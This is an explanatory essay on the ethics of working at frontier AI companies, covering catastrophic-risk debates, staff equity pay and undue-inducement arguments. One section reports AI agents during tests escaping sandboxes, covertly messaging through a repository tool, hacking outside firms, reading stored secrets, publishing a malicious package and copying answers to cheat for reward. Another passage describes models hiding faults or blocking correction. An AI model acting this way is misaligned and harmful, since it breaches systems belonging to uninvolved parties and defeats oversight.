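# Pay, participation and refusal: the ethics of working on frontier AI that may be catastrophic

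## Who builds frontier AI, and why some of them fear it

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and some smaller firms do the same kind of work. People now debate the ethics of working for these companies because they pay some of their staff fortunes, while many staff, including founders and chief executives, say in public that the work could end in catastrophe. Scientists have faced versions of this problem before, most famously over weapons, but in AI the people giving the warnings are often the ones doing the work.

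### The work

Making a model starts with pretraining. Researchers feed a neural network enormous amounts of text, code and images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers until the network predicts each next fragment well. The researchers choose the data, the network's design and how to use a limited amount of computation. Infrastructure engineers keep many thousands of specialised chips running throughout.

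The resulting model is knowledgeable and hard to steer, so other researchers train it further, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Contractors supply much of the material for this stage. They write sample answers, rank the model's answers, or devise problems whose solutions a computer can check. They work by the task, hour or project, often through another firm, without employee status or company shares.

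In safety research, alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue what its developers intend, interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside it do, and evaluators test it for dangerous abilities before release. Product teams turn the model into something people will pay for. Recruiters, lawyers and accountants keep the company running but don't work on the models.

These jobs can't be divided into dangerous ones and protective ones, because a model that does what users want is safer and also sells better. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) describes executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic arguing that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't.

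### What they are afraid of

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Much of the worry is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human direction. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need to make, and to Vernor Vinge, who used the argument to predict runaway progress.

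The argument that developers could lose control of AI starts with how models are trained. Developers do not write down a model's aims. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and a model can score well while pursuing something its makers never wanted. In a weak system, people notice the problem and retrain the model. A system that plans and hacks better than they do might hide the problem or block the correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no off switch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out in pursuit of something else is more likely than a malicious one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time available for catching the mistake. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe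 a slower route without a rebellion, in which the systems that make up a society each drift away from human influence.

### What insiders say

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Evan Hubinger, a colleague, agreed with it. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company and was staying, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to get one.

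The 10% is a personal judgment that can't be checked against past cases, because the event has never happened. The second remark may be more useful evidence, because it concerns the current state of work that Hubinger supervises. "We have no plan" is also harder to read as a boast about the product's power than talk of extinction is, particularly from a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

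Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Marks gave no figures. Senior employees might be more concerned because they have better information, or because companies founded on worry about AI promote worried people. Still, the remark counts against the idea that only nervous junior staff are afraid and that leaders merely humour them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10–25%, according to a syndicated article on NDTV. That phrase covers more than extinction, so his estimate can't be compared directly with Hubinger's.

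The broadest statement from inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees published on 28 July. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

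Some of the coverage claimed more than the text did, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories were asking for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The count varies because people kept signing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 on the first day, and the programmer Simon Willison found 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

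Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Because signing was voluntary, the list doesn't show what share of the workforce agrees, and someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could sign in good conscience as a precaution. The personal comments are blunter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

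### The break-ins of 2026

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sealed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that they did it to cheat on the test. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarises the technical account OpenAI published in August.

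The test measured whether models could find and exploit security flaws on their own. The agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, used a repository tool as an improvised message board and later exploited a previously unknown flaw in the tool to reach the internet. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

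The routine parts of the account matter most for thinking about individual responsibility. About a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen the message board and seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have reinforced the habit. In one case, an agent exploited a vulnerability to get at the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for success. People had designed that exercise and its scoring as part of their ordinary jobs.

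After the disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), said that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

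By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It had found a fourth incident, from January, and had rerun parts of the earlier ones with altered evidence. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers made the signs of a real network clearer, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The company found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

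Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had also breached an outside service after a similar misconfiguration. Irregular, a contracted testing firm, supplied the environment and was also involved in the Anthropic incidents and another at OpenAI.

These episodes support part of the loss-of-control story. While pursuing a score, models crossed boundaries that nobody meant them to cross, and skilled staff missed or misjudged what was happening. The episodes don't show a model that had power as a goal, or one that people could not stop. They also happened during safety testing, some of it run by a contractor, so work in a safety job can still do harm.

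### Outside opinion

The most widely circulated survey figures are old. AI Impacts, a research group, polled machine-learning researchers in 2022 and got a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the group's 2023 survey again produced a median of 5% on the general question, with a mean of 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because, he told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the questions assumed a doomer's perspective. Estimates also depend on who is asked. When the organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk put an adapted version of the question to their audience,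 the average answer was about 50%.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead put an open question to 4,260 researchers in mid-2024, asking what one thing about AI worried them most. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. This undermines the older surveys less than it seems to, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about something likelier. Most respondents also worked in universities, and the survey predates the events above by two years.

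More recent expert panels have again estimated probabilities, but with different thresholds for harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over the following five years, assuming no new precautions. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider risks at that level intolerable. But the survey counted either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and the second is a far lower threshold.

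The closest test of Hubinger's figure is Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. In it, experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 1% and 5% if it is rapid. The slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, already looks dated, because in September, as Klainerman recounts, OpenAI announced its AI agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert's estimate is well below Hubinger's, even though his was for everybody dying, and sooner.

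Some researchers think even these numbers are far too high. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. TVW reported him as saying that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and hear. An engineer who agrees with LeCun can stop worrying about extinction, but still faces the awkward question of whether to help a few large companies build that AI.

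Klainerman argues that those who predict an intelligence explosion should explain how it would happen. Existing systems do improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying model. But in each case, Klainerman argues, people set the objective, and the process does not sustain itself. Similarly, biologists can make many of the components of a living cell but cannot assemble one. Optimisation also works towards a given target, and Klainerman doubts that any target could have led a machine to calculus or general relativity.

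That demand is fair, and it is a strong objection to confident talk of a singularity. It is a weaker objection to the letter's narrower worry, which requires only that automated research move faster than the people checking it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did so without any new theory. The sceptics have good reason to distrust precise odds of extinction, but they need a further argument to conclude that the risk is practically zero, and the events of 2026 make that conclusion harder to defend.

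### Three questions

An engineer who has weighed all this might put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. A test pilot may accept a 5% risk of dying for a fee, because the risk is the pilot's own. But almost all the danger from frontier AI falls on third parties, who neither agreed to the work nor earn anything from it. The engineer's willingness to take the risk therefore does little to settle whether the work is ethical, and there are three questions to keep separate.

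Whether it is ethical for someone to take part depends on the size of the risk, how much their job adds to or reduces it, and what would happen if someone else did the job. A pretraining researcher and an office manager at the same company could agree on the odds of catastrophe and still reach different answers.

Work that is wrong at an ordinary wage is still wrong at a huge one, but the huge wage might make that harder to see. A contractor who needs this month's money also faces a different kind of pressure from a researcher who is already rich.

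A person who objects to the work might refuse one task, argue inside the company, warn outsiders or resign, and each of these needs its own justification. Coxon and Hubinger agreed publicly that the danger was real, but only Coxon left.

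## What employees and contractors are paid

Frontier AI companies pay much of their employees' compensation in equity (company shares or the right to buy them), which employees receive gradually as long as they stay. Someone who resigns can therefore give up far more than a salary. Contractors usually receive only a fee, so if they object to the work, they risk losing that income but not equity.

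### How equity works

OpenAI lists salaries of more than $500,000 a year for some technical roles, according to Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report*. Safety jobs can pay as well. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* mentions that OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post dealing with AI risk, at $555,000 plus equity.

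Companies grant equity mainly as options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share later at an exercise price fixed when the company grants the option. If the exercise price is $1 and the share later trades at $80, the holder can still buy it for $1, but if the share never rises above $1, the option is worthless. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share for which the employee pays nothing, so it has some value as long as the company does. Young companies tend to grant options while their shares are cheap and switch to stock units as the shares become expensive.

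Both kinds of equity normally vest, meaning they become the worker's own on a schedule, usually over about four years and only if the worker stays. Someone who leaves halfway keeps what has vested and forfeits the rest. Private companies often attach a second condition to stock units, such as a stock-market listing, so that employees don't owe tax on shares they can't sell.

Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that any sale of its stock without the board's approval was void, as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, in which the company lets them sell a limited number of shares at a set price, either to outside investors or back to the company. In Anthropic's May 2025 tender offer, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, with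 a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

Once a company is listed, anyone can buy its shares, but insiders can't immediately sell all of theirs. They sign a lock-up, which Financial Express describes as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing, so that heavy insider selling doesn't push down the price.

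Research scientists and machine-learning engineers differ much more in equity than in salary. Pave (2026), a company that sells pay data to employers, found a median base salary of $321,000 for machine-learning engineers at one senior grade and slightly less for research scientists. But the median research scientist hired at that grade received $4.09 million in equity, more than double the engineers' figure. At private companies in the San Francisco Bay Area that had raised billions, the top tenth of packages for the most senior scientists started at roughly $45–60 million. Pave benefits when employers find this market confusing, but it takes its figures directly from companies' payroll and equity systems. The grants normally vest over several years, so the $4.09 million is not annual pay.

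### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the initial sale raised $81 billion, beating the record SpaceX had set in June. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering at $83 a share, selling 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares the banks had exercised their right to buy. Its prospectus for investors listed 88 risk factors. The first, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, was that the company's models had behaved in unintended and misaligned ways and might do so again.

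Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. On that date, people holding its options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. A paper gain is the estimated value of the shares minus the cost of exercising the options. The average exercise price was $2.91, compared with 52 cents for options granted up to 2023 and $1.30 for those granted in 2024.

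The $119 billion figure is based on a pre-listing estimate of about $70 a share. At the offer price of $83, the gain on the same options would have been roughly $142 billion.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reached a still larger figure, which made headlines, by adding 1.03 billion restricted stock units to the 1.77 billion shares under option and multiplying the total by $83. The result is $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees. The article points out that this is an average and that it ignores the exercise price, though paying that price on every option would cost only about $5 billion.

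Vesting makes a much bigger difference. According to NDTV Profit's account of the filing, staff had not yet met the service condition on the stock units when the company listed, and nearly two-fifths of the option gains were also unvested in September. Together, about three-fifths of the pool would go to its holders only if they kept working. Some of the rest probably belongs to former staff, in which case dividing it among current staff overstates their share.

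### How many became rich

Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* notes, so outsiders can only estimate the number of Anthropic millionaires. The two most quoted estimates come from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, and Sacra, a research firm. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports both. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports a third, which investors gave to the broadcaster CNBC.

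| Who made the estimate | What it counts | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | Employees with equity above $1 million | About 5,100 |
| Hill | Employees with equity above $10 million | Up to 2,800 |
| Hill | Non-founder employees with equity of at least $100 million | 598 |
| Sacra | Current and former employees with at least $1 million in vested equity, before tax | About 2,800 |
| Investors, through CNBC | Early employees with shares worth at least $100 million | At least 400 |

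Hill and Sacra give very different estimates of the number of millionaires, but they counted different things. Sacra counted only vested equity, included people who had left, and assumed a company value of $1.35 trillion, below the value at the offer price. Both firms modeled their figures using assumptions about when people joined, how much they received and how many stayed, and Reuters could not verify either set.

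Hill's estimate is possible, because the minimum holdings for everyone in its bands add up to about $84 billion, well under the known pool of $232.5 billion, but many other distributions would fit too. It is safe to say that thousands of people became millionaires on paper, since even Sacra's narrower count supports that. The number with $100 million is much less certain.

The wealth also spread unusually widely. Mint reported that SpaceX's listing, after more than two decades as a private company, made millionaires of about 4,400 of its roughly 22,000 staff. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised for an administrator to manage calendars, conferences and expenses, offering $140,000 to $190,000 with equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, told Reuters that a very junior early employee should do better than someone who took a very senior job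 just before the listing.

Someone's wealth is a poor guide to how much they contribute to any danger. An administrator hired in 2022 may be wealthier than a scientist who joined in 2026 to design the next model.

Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 230 million and 240 million shares, worth about $19–20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give 80% of that stake to philanthropy, though the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable.

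Anthropic also encourages its staff to give by matching the shares they pledge to charity. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and receive a three-to-one match. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one. An employee who wants none of the money personally may therefore still care a great deal about the share price.

### When staff can sell

Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results early next year. Investors who own less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on 15 December, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

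After those first two opportunities, most staff will have to use a trading plan, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date. American rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is asking many of its workers to wait 60. Companies usually reserve these plans for executives. They let managers share sensitive information with staff without worrying that somebody will trade on it.

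The lock-up also means that an employee who comes to distrust the company can't quickly get rid of the shares, even by resigning, because it covers former employees too. Someone who quits and warns the public may reduce the value of their own savings, which bears on whether high pay buys silence.

The founders face a longer lock-up of up to a year on most of their shares, but they seem to have sold some in the offering. Each had planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, for about $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. Existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares, seven times that number. If those were the founders' shares, each founder raised about $280 million before fees, at $83 a share.

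Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options at $1.30 in 2024. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reports that Rao sold 830,000 shares on 27 November for $75.2 million.

How much people get depends heavily on when they sell. In April 2026, holders sold about $4.66 billion of stock in an Anthropic tender offer at $25.91 a share, less than a third of the November offer price. After the listing, the shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at $97.17 and fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. By 4 December they were trading at $126.

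One of the jumps, a rise of 15.9%, came on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, saying it wanted to meet safety goals. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong revenue and the shares' entry into widely followed MSCI indices, so the delay may have had little to do with the rise. Still, employees who held shares did not lose money on the day their company postponed the work.

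### A hypothetical grant

It is hard to learn much about an individual's choices from totals this large. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in November 2024 and received 20,000 options at $1.30 each, vesting evenly over four years. The engineer and the grant size are hypothetical, but the prices are real.

Exercising all 20,000 options would cost $26,000. At $83 the shares would be worth $1.66 million, so the gain before tax is about $1.63 million:

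20,000 × ($83 − $1.30) = $1,634,000

Under the 10% rule, the engineer could cash out about $163,000 of that on the first day, or half as much if the limit applied only to vested equity. By then two years had passed and half of the options had vested. An engineer who left then would forfeit the other 10,000, worth $817,000 at the offer price. For an engineer who stayed, those options would vest at about $34,000 a month, on top of salary.

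The share price can change these sums quickly. At November's low of $73.85, the gain on the full grant would have been $1.45 million. Nine days later, at $126, it would have been $2.49 million.

Companies normally set the exercise price at the estimated value of a share on the day of the grant, so in 2024 this engineer was offered a chance to profit from any growth in about $26,000 worth of stock, not $1.6 million. The company might have failed, so the engineer may have hoped for a fortune but could not have counted on one. In November 2026, the engineer could work out from the share price how much leaving would cost. This difference matters for deciding whether the pay was an improper inducement to take the job, to stay in it, or neither.

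### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI, which has not gone public, gave its roughly 4,000 employees an average of about $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. The Journal calculated that this was about 34 times the inflation-adjusted average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

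OpenAI also told staff that it would drop a rule requiring six months' work before any equity vested. The Journal expected the change to push pay up further. The change also means that new recruits who dislike what they find lose less equity if they leave within a few months.

Staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost £258 million in 2025, for an average of 110 people, according to company accounts reported in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) breaks the sum down into £87.4 million in wages and salaries, £167.8 million in stock-based pay and £2.8 million in pensions and other benefits. That averages almost £800,000 in wages and salaries and £1.5 million in stock per employee. Median full-time pay in Britain is just under £40,000 a year.

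Few of the 110 are likely to have earned exactly that. The office employs researchers as well as people in sales, marketing and government affairs, whom Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) expects to earn much less. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* explains that the £167.8 million is an accounting cost the company recorded for the year, not money it paid out, so about two-thirds of the average package was in a form that staff could not freely spend.

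In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in a tender offer, an average of about $11 million each. Around 75 sold the maximum of $30 million each. OpenAI required people to wait two years before selling, so this was the first opportunity for many who had joined after ChatGPT's release. The company held another sale, of about $7 billion, in August 2026, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. OpenAI's employees can therefore become rich before the company is listed, but the company decides when they may sell and how much.

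The highest figures come from Meta's attempt to hire its rivals' researchers in 2025, but they are uncertain. Altman complained that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff $100 million bonuses, and said nobody had yet accepted. Other reports put packages for some top researchers at $300 million, or in rare cases $1 billion.

These estimates may be of different things. A bonus can be cash on arrival, while a package may consist mostly of shares that vest over years. Altman also had an interest in making the offers sound enormous and his staff sound loyal. Meta recruited more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, but that doesn't show what any of them received. The competition also raised pay for some who stayed. In August 2025, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, a few worth millions.

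### Contractors

A contractor paid by the hour to rank a model's answers earns the same rate whether the company's value rises or falls. Outside advisers are occasionally an exception. The lock-up in Anthropic's prospectus covers current and former consultants as well as employees, which suggests that some consultants hold shares.

Contractors' tasks and circumstances vary. Some outside testers are contractors to the AI company but salaried employees of a specialist firm. A professor who writes expert questions at the weekend can quit more easily than someone who labels data to pay the rent.

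At a hypothetical $50 an hour, a contractor would need about 32,700 paid hours, or some 16 years of full-time work, to earn what the engineer's grant was worth at the offer price. Infobae put the average package at OpenAI's British subsidiary at about $1,340 an hour.

The hourly rate can also make the job look better paid than it is. Unless the contract covers it, someone paid by the task earns nothing while waiting for tasks, reading instructions or redoing rejected work. Fifteen paid hours a week at $50 come to $39,000 a year. When an intermediary supplies the workers, the AI company pays the intermediary, which sets the workers' rate and keeps the difference. Those workers don't appear among the 110 people in OpenAI's British accounts, because they are not its employees.

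The work can stop as soon as the client has enough data or changes its plans. A contractor who refuses a project has no unvested shares to forfeit, and so loses far less money than the engineer would, but may lose the money for next month's rent, particularly if the intermediary responds by offering no further work. The engineer would forfeit $817,000 but keep vested options worth the same amount.

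Contractors may also know much less than employees about what they are helping to build. A chemist who writes a difficult question with a checkable answer can't tell from the task alone how the company will use it. The company might train a model on the question to make it better at chemistry, or hold the question back to test whether a model has become dangerously good at chemistry. The intermediary may not know either, or may have agreed not to name its client. A confidentiality clause can stop the chemist from discussing the work with other contractors, even though together they might work out what the project is for.

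Outside testers usually understand the purpose better because they need to know what to look for. They can still misjudge the danger, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests suggest.

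## When an offer of pay is an improper inducement

Medical research ethicists have long had to decide how much a hospital may offer a healthy person to take an untested drug. Their distinctions are useful for judging pay in AI. The one large difference is that a drug volunteer bears most of the trial's risk, while an AI engineer's work mostly endangers other people.

### Fees, bonuses, bribes and threats

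Suppose an AI company asks an outside tester to spend a holiday week checking whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The tester's usual fee is compensation, which makes up for time, effort or expense. Few people want to work that week, so the company adds $5,000. The extra money is an inducement, an offer meant to get someone to do something they otherwise wouldn't.

Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, point out that compensation can be fair or unfair because it can be compared with the effort or loss it is meant to match. They think it makes no sense to call an incentive fair, since the right amount is whatever gets the result efficiently. Most salaries both compensate and induce, and few people think worse of someone for working for the money.

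If the company offered another $20,000 for leaving a dangerous result out of the report, that would be bribery, an inducement to act against one's duties. The purpose of the offer makes it wrong, so a smaller sum would also be a bribe.

Coercion relies on a threat. For example, the company might refuse to pay for work the tester finished last month unless the tester also takes the holiday week. *Payment in challenge studies* uses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's test, under which a proposal is coercive if it would leave someone worse off than they would otherwise be and they have no reasonable alternative to complying. An offer of new money doesn't meet the first condition, because declining it leaves a person no worse off than before. Threatening to cancel an employee's vested shares could be coercive, because the employee already owns them. Losing unvested shares on resignation is different,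 however painful, because the employee agreed at the start to earn them by staying.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. If the company learns that the tester is behind on the rent and offers a quarter of the usual fee, the tester may accept willingly, be better off for it and still have a legitimate complaint.

### Undue inducement

The best-known definition of undue inducement comes from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote in 1979 after scandals over the abuse of research subjects. *Read the Belmont Report*, the health department's online copy, describes undue influence as the offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" to obtain compliance. This is nearly circular because it doesn't explain what makes a reward improper. The commission added that an ordinary inducement can become undue if the person is especially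 vulnerable, and admitted that nobody can say exactly where acceptable persuasion ends.

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and two colleagues set four conditions for an undue inducement, which Talukder (2011) quotes in *Ethics in Health Care*. Someone offers a person something desirable; the offer is so large that it is irresistible in the context; it leads the person to use bad judgment in an important decision; and that bad judgment creates a high enough chance of serious harm to the person's own interests. All four are necessary, so a volunteer who understands a small risk and takes it for a large sum has responded to an inducement, but not an undue one.

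*Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (Emanuel, 2004) uses the fourth condition, a substantial risk of serious harm, to argue that worrying about undue inducement is almost always a mistake. Before a medical trial can recruit anyone, an independent ethics committee has to find its risks reasonable. If the committee has done its job, the trial doesn't expose volunteers to a substantial risk of serious harm, so the fourth condition can't hold, whatever the trial pays. If the risks are unreasonable, the committee should stop the trial even if the volunteers are unpaid. Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please* likewise says that only the condition about serious risk matters ethically.

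One objection is that committees make mistakes. Chi, Owino and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, report other researchers' warnings against relying too heavily on committees to work as they should. Emanuel answers that such a mistake is a failure of the system that protects volunteers, and that calling it undue inducement misplaces the blame. He seems right about that, but his argument is reassuring only to the extent that the system works.

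Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, raise a different objection. Someone might distrust the researchers and strongly want to refuse, but be unable to bring themselves to turn the money down. Al and colleagues argue that the money then controls the decision, which is wrong even if the study is perfectly safe. They suggest limiting incentives to €100, on top of any compensation, until there is better evidence. They don't propose such limits for jobs, because they think research on people's bodies requires a higher standard of voluntariness than office work does.

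A company can hire people to build a new AI model without an ethics committee first approving the risk to the public. The company can assess that risk itself, but it has a large financial interest in the answer. Emanuel's argument depends on an independent body setting and enforcing a limit on risk, so it can't show that high pay in AI is harmless. It does suggest that such a limit would be a better remedy than a salary cap. The limit would apply to the model however much its builders earned, whereas under a cap the company would build the same model with lower-paid staff.

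His definition also fits AI work poorly because it concerns harm to the person who accepts the offer. An AI engineer is more like the scientist running a trial than a volunteer in it. Members of the public are in the volunteer's position, but they have not consented. Grant and Sugarman warn scientists not to conclude that a risk is reasonable just because people will take it for money. The fact that talented people want to work at an AI company is an even weaker reason to conclude that the company's risk to the public is reasonable.

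The closest case to frontier AI work that Grant and Sugarman discuss is the hepatitis research at Willowbrook State School in New York, where researchers infected children with intellectual disabilities. Parents who enrolled a child secured a residential place that was otherwise hard to get. Grant and Sugarman object that the offer used the parents' concern for their children to overcome a reluctance that came from the same concern. The parents at least had the authority to make medical decisions for their own children, whereas an engineer has no authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of strangers.

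### When the money overcomes a principle

Grant and Sugarman don't think the size of a payment matters in itself. Paying $1,000 for a psychological questionnaire would be foolish, they say, but not unethical. They are suspicious of an offer when the person depends on whoever is making it, when the research is degrading or particularly risky, or when only a large sum will overcome the person's strong aversion. They are most suspicious when that aversion is a matter of principle. For example, they call offering religious people large sums to work on the sabbath a form of bribery, because it is an attempt to make people act against what they see as their duties.

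This kind of offer can be wrong even when it clouds no one's judgment. *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion* describes people who want an incentive so much that they knowingly act against deeply held values. An AI researcher could estimate the danger correctly, believe the work is wrong and take the job for the money anyway. This case doesn't meet Emanuel's four conditions, because the researcher has judged the facts well and personally faces very little of the risk, but it is the kind that worries Grant and Sugarman.

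A person's principled aversion to a job can show that an offer of pay is corrupting them, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong, because their principles may be mistaken. Someone who sincerely objects to vaccines might take a well-paid job in a vaccination clinic, for example, but their objection would not make the clinic's work wrong.

Employers also usually can't tell whether someone has a moral objection to a job, a difficulty Grant and Sugarman acknowledge. An AI company that advertises a high salary isn't trying to overcome any particular person's principles. But if a researcher turns down the job on moral grounds and the company responds by doubling the offer, it can no longer claim it didn't know about the objection.

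### Hazard pay and other people's lives

People in dangerous jobs often earn more than people with similar skills in safe ones. Economists express the difference as:

extra wage = extra risk of death × value of a statistical life

Suppose working on an oil rig raises a worker's annual risk of death by one in 10,000. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, the extra wage should be $1,000 a year. If 10,000 workers each accept that risk for $1,000, they will receive $10 million in total, and on average one of them will die. The $10 million is the total paid for many small risks, not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, notes that US government agencies routinely use values of about $10 million or more when they set safety policy.

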